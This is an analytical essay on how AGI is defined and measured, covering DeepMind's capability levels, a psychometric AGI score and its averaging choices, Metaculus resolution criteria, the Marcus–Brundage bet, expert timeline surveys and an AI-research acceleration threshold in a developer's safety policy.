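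The percentiles compare AI only with people who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. This makes Level 2, Competent AGI, harder to reach than it sounds, because nobody is skilled at most tasks. A typical accountant can't read an X-ray or translate Welsh. A Competent AGI would match the typical practitioner in most fields, giving it a wider range than any human. A system at the 30th percentile of every profession would also have a wider range than any human, but it would still be rated Level 1.

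Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability, on a scale from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone. The Charter's definition of AGI includes autonomy. Under DeepMind's approach, a very capable system can be AGI even if its owner uses it only as an adviser.

### What the levels leave open

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark and declined to fix the share of tasks that counts as "most", though they expected that share to be very high and probably below 100 percent. A system at the 95th percentile on 70 percent of tasks and the 20th percentile on the rest would be an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging if it means 90 percent.

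GPT-5.5's level depends heavily on which tasks are used to measure it. It did at least as well as the professional in 84.9 percent of GDPval comparisons, which would put it between Competent and Expert on that office work. But it completed only 6.3 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Giving it an overall level requires first deciding how much each kind of work should count.

The grid has six levels of performance but only two of generality. A system that was excellent at law, accounting and programming but useless at everything else would fit neither generality column well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, these levels depend on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

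Aguilera Briones raises a different problem, which is that DeepMind wrote the scale and still helps choose benchmarks, certify results and revise the levels. Having several levels makes it harder to shift a single threshold, but no agreed procedure stops DeepMind from changing what a level requires. The scale would also grade DeepMind's own systems alongside those of other companies.

### Minimal AGI and Shane Legg's forecast

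Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" and later co-founded DeepMind, helped write the levels but also uses a simpler scale. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes this scale, which starts with "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental tasks most people can typically do. Next comes "full AGI", which covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and then superintelligence.

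Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The system would first have to pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system would then spend months looking for weak points, and would have to find none. This search resembles Chollet's standard for AGI, that nobody can create tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. The search would be hard to game because the developer couldn't know the tasks in advance. But the developer would have to give outsiders full access, and someone would have to choose the teams and decide when they had searched long enough.

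His forecast barely changed in 15 years. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* reports that in 2011 he wrote on his blog that AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028, and that he repeated this in 2023. In December 2025 he gave the same odds for minimal AGI, with full AGI three to six years later. In September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, he was still "comfortable" with 50 percent and thought it was too early to declare AGI, despite the claims from OpenAI and Nvidia.

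To keep the same number for so long, Legg must have expected AGI to come late in the period or grown more confident along the way. If AGI had the same chance of arriving each year, provided it hadn't already arrived, a 50 percent chance in 2011 would have shrunk to about 8 percent by the end of 2026, with two years left.

In November 2026 he raised the estimate to 65 percent, according to Inc. Russia, which links the change to a run of scientific results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Such a proof is better evidence of progress towards full AGI than towards minimal AGI, because very few people can prove a famous conjecture. Minimal AGI requires having no gaps in ordinary abilities, and a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis while still having several. The proof could still be indirect evidence for minimal AGI if it shows that AI is improving quickly in general or will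 speed up research into the remaining gaps.

DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, sets a higher standard than Legg's minimal AGI. Marcus (2026) quotes him in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* as requiring "all the cognitive capabilities" humans can exhibit. These include inventing a theory like general relativity, which he considers much harder than solving an existing problem. He also requires physical skill, which DeepMind's levels don't. In January 2026 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, but a few months later he said 2030, give or take a year. The meaning of a DeepMind forecast of AGI around 2030 therefore depends on which of its leaders made it and how he defines AGI.

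### From a level to a profile

In March 2026 DeepMind researchers, including Legg and Morris, published a more detailed scheme. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

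Evaluators would give an AI system unpublished tasks for each faculty and have an outside party check the results. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school, then report what percentage of them the system beat on each faculty. This is a lower standard than in the 2023 levels, which compare systems with skilled adults.

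Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true for any one faculty but not for all ten together. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about 9 percent of people would fall below the median on all ten. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would outscore only those people on all ten, and another 9 percent would outscore it on all ten. The remaining 82 percent or so would score above the system on some faculties and below it on others.

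The paper gives profiles only for hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that there are few good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many of the better existing tests are public, so models may have trained on them. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest on the data-science site Kaggle to create the tests that are needed.

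### The score based on human IQ tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It gives scores for real models on a scale where 100 percent means AGI. The co-authors include Gary Marcus, an AGI sceptic, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the score.

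That theory is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, named after three psychologists. It comes from more than a century of research on which mental test scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one vocabulary test, for example, usually do well on another. Psychologists group narrow skills such as vocabulary into broad abilities, with general intelligence above them all. Nearly all the major IQ tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this model to some degree.

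Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the model into ten domains, each worth 10 percent of the total.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain why the Congress of Vienna met | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0% | 7% |
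| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a short story 48 hours later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has been rotated | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech or compare two rhythms | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React to a colour or draw circles with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
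| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, while GPT-5 scored zero only in long-term memory storage and got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. This is the "jagged" profile typical of AI, far above most people in some areas and far below them in others.

The testing method varies. On pattern puzzles, a model gets no credit below the human median, partial credit from the median and full credit from the 90th percentile. The team keeps two sets of these puzzles private. Elsewhere the threshold is a score on an existing benchmark, such as more than 95 percent on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, provided the model hasn't memorised them. GPT-5 earned none of the four points for avoiding invented facts, which require a model to hallucinate less than 5 percent of the time on a set of factual questions.

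Many tasks have no official set of questions. For these, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the task, give examples and let anyone grade a system with the best tests available. A developer can't easily train for questions that nobody has written yet. But graders can reach different totals for the same system, and a company grading its own model could interpret the instructions generously.

GPT-5's score does not mean that AI is 57 percent of the way to AGI, because 23 of its 43 missing points are in long-term memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, which didn't improve at all from GPT-4. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. At that pace it would reach 100 in early 2029, but only if those three areas start to improve.

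No model after GPT-5 appears to have an official score. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025 the team had thought a score of 100 percent unlikely within a year. Brockman announced the AGI era eleven months later, but we can't judge the team's prediction from his announcement without a score for Astra on this scale.

### Nine perfect scores and a zero

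Adding up scores from ten domains lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. A system that scores 100 percent in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage would average 90 percent, even though it would forget each day's work by the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example, call the condition "amnesia", and recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

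One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the product zero, so this system would score zero instead of 90.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise. He uses a family of averages in which a number p controls how far strong domains can make up for weak ones:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

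Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and when p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 scores about 24 percent and GPT-4 scores 7 percent. He uses 58 percent as GPT-5's ordinary average, though the domain scores in the table add up to 57.

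Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down. As a result, he reports a geometric mean of 16 percent for GPT-5, when a true zero would make it zero. This choice has less effect on the final score of 24 percent, which would be about 22 with a true zero. But the final score is very sensitive to small improvements in the weakest domain. If GPT-5 had scored 1 percent on memory storage instead of zero, its ordinary average would have risen by a tenth of a point, but its final score would have risen from 24 to about 36, even though a user would hardly notice the difference between no memory and 1 percent of normal memory.

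Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24 percent is much closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on the second version of ARC-AGI, which were about 10 to 18 percent depending on the configuration. This is weak support, because GPT-5.6 reached 92.5 percent on that test in July 2026, and the match would last only if the balance of its abilities had improved as much. His measure also depends on which tests go into it. When he applied it to 17 ordinary benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 percent, not far below its plain average of 72, because its lowest result was 23.4 percent and there was no zero to pull the score down.

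The case for a strict average is that some abilities are bottlenecks. A system that can't remember yesterday will struggle with a month-long project however good its mathematics is. But not all abilities are like this: a deaf adult might score zero on auditory processing, and so zero on the geometric mean, yet nobody would conclude that deaf people lack general intelligence. Whatever the value of p, an average doesn't show whether a weakness is serious or minor. Judging that requires looking at the profile and knowing what the system is for.

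### Whether human abilities are the right categories

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model describes how people differ from one another. Human abilities tend to go together, so a short puzzle test can reveal a lot about how someone will do on other tasks, but it may reveal much less about a machine. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers should check whether human tests are suitable for computers before using them. Desai and colleagues found that AI benchmarks often fail to separate the abilities they are named for, which adds to the concern.

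Tests designed for people can also miss abilities that almost everyone has. Psychologists find factors by looking at differences between people, so a skill that every healthy adult has will not show up as a factor. Most adults can remember why they walked into a meeting and notice when they are repeating themselves. Designers of IQ tests have little reason to check for these abilities, but an AI agent might lack them.

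Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say that puzzle-solving predicts people's performance on other mental tests but may not do so for AI, and they use the puzzles only to measure abstract reasoning. Evaluators can still sensibly use the model as a checklist to avoid overlooking memory or hearing, but this use lacks much of the original research's authority. A century of evidence about how human abilities vary doesn't show that a machine with all ten abilities has general intelligence.

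### Whether the weights should be equal

Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10 percent because they don't know which abilities matter most in AI, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. The choice has a large effect on the score. If GPT-5's three best domains (general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing) counted for 20 percent each and the other seven shared the remaining 40 percent, its score would be 74. If memory storage, speed and working memory counted for 20 percent each instead, and the other seven shared the rest, its score would be about 43.

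Weighting the domains equally also produces some strange comparisons between skills. Moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth 1 percent of the total, the same as planning. Speed has ten parts and reasoning has five, so each part of speed gets a small weight, but the two domains count equally. Equal weighting is easy to understand and hard to rig, but it still reflects a judgement that speed matters as much as reasoning.

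### Whether tools can stand in for memory

GPT-5's zero for memory storage depends partly on the test's rules. Testers must teach the model something, give it at least 48 hours of other experiences, and then question it in a new session with external tools turned off. Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual substitutes for this kind of memory "capability contortions". A model can keep a huge amount of text in view, but this takes a lot of computation and works poorly for tasks that last weeks. It can also look up facts online, but a search won't find what a colleague said a few days ago.

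Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They point out that customers never use the model alone and that developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. But if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures what it remembers. They suggest giving people the same tools as the AI, which makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory. Brockman is more permissive and considers a scratchpad as good as memory inside the model.

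Whether a notes file counts as memory storage matters much more under a geometric mean. Full marks for memory storage would raise GPT-5's ordinary score from 57 to 67, but its geometric mean from zero to about 61.

Brockman's view seems closer to right for judging whether a product is AGI. A person who keeps a diary is not cheating, and a system's notes should be acceptable too if it can use them a week later without help. The test could therefore allow notes that the system writes for itself but still ban internet search. The stricter rule is better for finding out what a model lacks, because a good notes file can hide that the model hasn't learned anything.

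### What the score does not predict

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score is not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion". They test AI for the abilities of an educated person, not for specialised skills that employers pay for, and leave out physical work. They use the term "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

They add that some important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure, or carry out all AI research without human help. None of these obviously requires a sense of rhythm or fast reactions, so a system could be dangerous with a score well below 100 percent. A government that waited for a perfect score could act far too late.

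## Forecasting questions that must decide when AGI has arrived

A forecasting question about AGI needs resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it, because somebody eventually has to decide who was right. A profile of ten scores, by contrast, can leave open whether a system is AGI.

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 20 percent. A common scoring method squares the gap between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If AGI arrives by then, the first forecaster's penalty is 0.04 and the second's is 0.64. If people can't agree on whether AGI has arrived, neither forecaster gets a score, and both can claim to have been right.

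Without scored forecasts, nobody can check whether events that forecasters call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Scoring shorter-range predictions helps only a little. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well at predicting what AI would do in 2025.

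### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction. An author listed as Anthony (2020) opened its older question about AGI, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), opened that August. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* keeps a February 2026 copy of the harder question's rules. Each question requires a single system to meet four conditions and be able to explain what it is doing.

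| Question | Condition | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed, and the contest has ended |
| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | Reportedly met, and obsolete as a test |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT maths from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Ability far exceeded, but the data limit is almost impossible to check |
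| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, using only the screen and normal controls, after less than 100 hours of play | No known demonstration by a general model |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose it | No known demonstration |
| General | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions | No known demonstration |
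| General | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions by Hendrycks and colleagues | Met |
| General | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a set called APPS at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but developers now use harder tests |

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, posted that the Atari game was the only requirement for weakly general AI still unmet. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. The rules require a single system, but his citing three is a minor problem because newer models can generally do what older ones could.

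The Turing test is a better reason to doubt him. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest of the four conditions, because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the system fail. A judge can ask for something the developer forbids and see whether the system refuses. A model could therefore fail because its developer was careful, even if it could imitate a person well.

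The SAT condition is the most outdated. In 2020, a limit of ten SAT exams in the training data was a sensible guard against contamination. Developers have since trained their models on much of the internet, which contains many more SAT exams than that, and they rarely disclose their data. Read strictly, the rule could disqualify a model that does research mathematics because its training data included too many SAT exams.

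Recent results in other games suggest that the Atari condition is within reach. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast had Astra finish Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, for about $571 in computing costs. But the game stayed paused while the model thought, and the software gave the model its character's position. The same setup would break the Atari rule, which allows only what appears on the screen. Forecasters could also disagree about whether pauses count towards the 100 hours.

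A developer could also meet the conditions without building anything very general, by training one existing model specifically on SAT maths, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. It would still be a single system and could describe its progress through the game, but it might have become worse at everything else. An older page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, shows that the question's title used to be bolder. "Weakly general" is more modest, but the question is still about four particular tasks.

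Metaculus still listed both questions as open in the second half of 2026. The median forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For general AI, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

A third question on the site concerns how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear. The median answer was 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, about ten months before the first "general" AI. Adding medians like this is crude, and far fewer people answered the third question. Still, the order makes some sense, because the "general" system has to build a model car and the superintelligent one may not have to.

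The forecasts have moved a great deal. Soon after GPT-4 came out, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the forecast date for general AI had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. The date was April 2030 in early 2025, June 2033 that October, and November 2030 in the latest list. FutureSearch found a similar reversal among the forecasters it tracked. Nearly all of them moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

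The forecast date for weakly general AI moved from 2026 to October 2027, then only one month earlier, to September 2027. It is now later than in 2023, although AI has improved greatly since then. Forecasters may have underestimated how hard the Atari game would be, or realised that a condition can stay unmet because nobody bothers to demonstrate it.

### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus, the AGI sceptic, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose a more varied set of tasks and left the details to judges. On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

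| Who can do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
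| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds Brundage would need about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even. But both men promised to donate their full amount whoever wins, so the winner decides where all $22,000 goes. The odds therefore reflect Brundage's confidence in 2024 more than what he stands to lose.

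Developers may use more than one system for the ten tasks, but not ten completely separate ones. For each task, they may spend about $1 million on computing and ten person-weeks on adapting the AI. A task counts even if nobody has done it by the deadline, as long as the judges think it was feasible within those limits. Both men must approve the judges, who can consult anyone they like and take months to decide.

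Requiring eight passes makes the bet much harder than the list's easier entries suggest. Only six tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so an AI that did all six perfectly would still need two of the hardest four. A person who passed eight would be extraordinary. Two of the easier tasks are also harder than they look. Marcus and Brundage later specified that the obituaries should match those in the New York Times, which most adults could not write, and few programmers would promise to write 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

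Converting proofs is probably the most achievable of the hardest four. The AGI Society noted that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra helped put another OpenAI model's Navier–Stokes proof into a form a computer could check. The bet's clarified test is stricter. It requires success on every paper in a set, with a suggested size of 20, drawn from different areas of mathematics and limited to papers that build on material already in computer-readable libraries. A system that can convert 97 percent of such papers would pass a 20-paper test only about 54 percent of the time.

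Astra has made progress on the video game task too. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt. Kenny had spent months building software to help language models play, but Astra wrote its own without any code from him. It could also consult outside information, including the game's source code. The win is good evidence of long-range planning, but weaker evidence that Astra can learn a new game, because NetHack is decades old. ARC-AGI-3 has the opposite problem, because its games are new but very simple. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether the two results together complete the task.

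Marcus did not think AI was close. Diario TI reports that in his reply to Huang in September 2026, he estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria. He could be right about Astra and still lose, because the bet covers not just one released model but anything an AI could do by the end of 2027 with a large budget and some adaptation.

Forecasters expected Gary Marcus to win when the bet was new. In January 2025, 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83 percent chance. On related questions, forecasters gave AI a 99 percent chance of answering questions about a novel reliably before 2030, and a 90 percent chance of converting arbitrary proofs. People who were nearly certain about individual tasks still backed Marcus because the bet had an earlier deadline and required AI to complete eight tasks.

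### How wording moves the date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. One group of 1,714 forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A separate question, which received 774 answers, was about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

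Each person gave three years, each paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. That year was 2047 for the question about all tasks and 2116 for the one about all occupations.

These dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. The second date should be about the same as the first, or earlier, but it came 69 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which had 352 respondents, reported a similar gap, with forecasts of about 2061 for every task and about 2138, or 122 years away, for full automation.

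Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" or, despite the instructions, imagine employers actually replacing their staff. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about such a job, they would probably choose a later date.

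Answers also depended on whether respondents were given a probability and asked for a year, or given a year and asked for a probability. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers put the 50 percent point 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the combined date moved 13 years earlier over a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

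One of the survey's narrower forecasts already looks too cautious. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. About three years later, according to the AGI Society, OpenAI announced that one of its models had produced a proposed solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes. Respondents had expected this task to be among the last that AI would achieve, though a single early success can't show that the whole survey was too cautious.

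Newer surveys still disagree by about two decades. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its forecasters, who had been about right on benchmark scores for 2025, gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in April and May 2026 when a commercial AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record on earlier questions.

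The experts' date is later than the one from 2023, even though this definition is in some ways easier to meet than "every task better and more cheaply" and they had seen two more years of rapid progress. One reason may be that the question is about when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, not directly about the AI. Experts can be slow to agree, and the forecast has to include that delay.

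The 2050 date also assumes that the panel will agree at some point before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Without this assumption, a 50 percent chance overall corresponds to a 62.5 percent chance in the experts' dated forecasts, because 62.5 percent of 80 percent is 50 percent. That point is halfway between their median date of 2050 and their 75 percent date of 2065, or about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers, but a headline date of 2050 makes the experts look more confident than they were.

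Forecasts about opinion are easy to misread. An earlier report from the same panel presented the share of panelists expected to choose a scenario as the probability that the scenario would happen. If you expect 28 percent of a jury to vote guilty, you don't think there is a 28 percent chance of a conviction. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after critics pointed out the error, according to discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. One critic, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), also cites a 2023 survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing some examples, it was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

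The panel did better on a question with a clear measurement. Forecasting Research Institute staff asked the experts to predict the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts could see within weeks that they had probably been too cautious, but they will have to wait much longer to check their forecasts for 2050.

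### A framework for judging AGI claims

Aguilera Briones proposes a framework, DAF-AGI, for examining a definition before anyone uses it to settle a claim. The first part grades the definition on five ranked criteria for how well it could decide a public dispute, to expose the choices it leaves unstated. For example, "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much time and help each side gets. The second part audits who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies a result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may revise the rules.

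Aguilera Briones used six approaches to defining AGI to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, with evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. DeepMind's levels, the psychometric score of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's measure of efficient learning did not. Economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The sixth approach is based on doubt that AGI is a useful category, and it produced no yes-or-no answer.

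The wording of the claim partly determines the result, because it mentions performance on many tasks and so passes the definition that counts tasks. The result is also becoming outdated, because scores on Chollet's tests have risen sharply since 2025. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and says that others need to apply the framework before anyone can call it validated.

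Forrester's declaration in September 2026 shows why the audit is the more useful half. Forrester announced that Astra met a definition of AGI that the firm had published 13 months earlier. Publishing the definition first is a strength, and neither Brockman nor Huang did so. But an auditor would want someone else to certify that the definition had been met. Forrester certified it itself, and it offers paying clients a full report and advice on what to do about it.

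### Precise rules or a judge

Precise criteria can reject a capable machine or accept a narrow one. The SAT rule could exclude a machine that is brilliant at mathematics, while a specially trained model could meet every criterion of the weak question and be good at little else. People also exploit gaps in the criteria when they have something to gain. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* criticizes prediction markets for constantly catching people out through games with resolution criteria. It also says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. That won't help much here, because a more accurate forecast of a badly worded question still predicts the wrong event.

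A judge can ignore a technicality, but forecasters must then partly predict how the judge will rule. Marcus and Brundage had little choice but to rely on judges, because nobody can write a test for an "Oscar-calibre" screenplay. Two sensible panels could still reach opposite verdicts on the same script, and with eight tasks needed, one such disagreement could decide the bet. Metaculus relies on its administrators to decide whether a two-hour Turing test was well designed, but uses a score for the exam questions.

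Even a question about what a company says may require judgment to resolve. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and easily resolved the question as no. If the question had been about Astra, someone would have had to decide whether Brockman's personal opinion counted as a claim by OpenAI.

Precise rules seem better to me for scoring forecasters, provided the question's title describes the feats and doesn't promise AGI. For a decision with serious consequences, such as a safety rule, a judge is worth the uncertainty, because being bound by an obsolete test does much more harm there. Changing the rules of an open question is harder to justify. A judge who could drop the limit on SAT exams would make the weak question more sensible, but could also drop the Montezuma's Revenge requirement, and 1,800 people would then have spent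 up to six years forecasting a different question.

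## Acceleration of AI research as the milestone

One milestone that avoids the word AGI is the point at which AI substantially speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold of this kind. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed in current models. Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had already roughly doubled.

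### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out the precautions the company plans to take against catastrophic risks from its models. Version 3 described the research threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either that AI improves twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done, and it clarified the definition in version 3.1.

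*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the version of Anthropic's milestone in force since July 2026. The milestone is reached only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the acceleration comes from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

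Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development by the time it reaches this milestone, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Faster development leaves less time to check that each new model is safe.

### The survey for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's earlier threshold was whether a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, relied partly on a staff survey. The system card, the technical document published with the model, reported that none of 16 respondents thought better tools could make the model a replacement for such a researcher within three months. Even if those 16 were a random sample, the result would be compatible with about 17 percent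 of staff thinking this was possible.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report from that month and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them. It also objected that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it. The newer threshold addresses the last objection because it concerns the pace of progress, not whether AI can replace anyone.

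METR had another reason to distrust such surveys. In its 2025 trial, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but the tasks had taken 19 percent longer with it. AI has improved too much since then for the slowdown to be a guide to current tools, but the trial still shows how badly people can judge their own speed. It has become difficult to repeat because, as METR (2026) found, developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

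### Time horizons

Measuring the pace of progress requires a scale that covers both weak and strong models. A single benchmark can't provide one because models saturate it within a few years. METR instead uses the time horizon, which was about four minutes for GPT-4.

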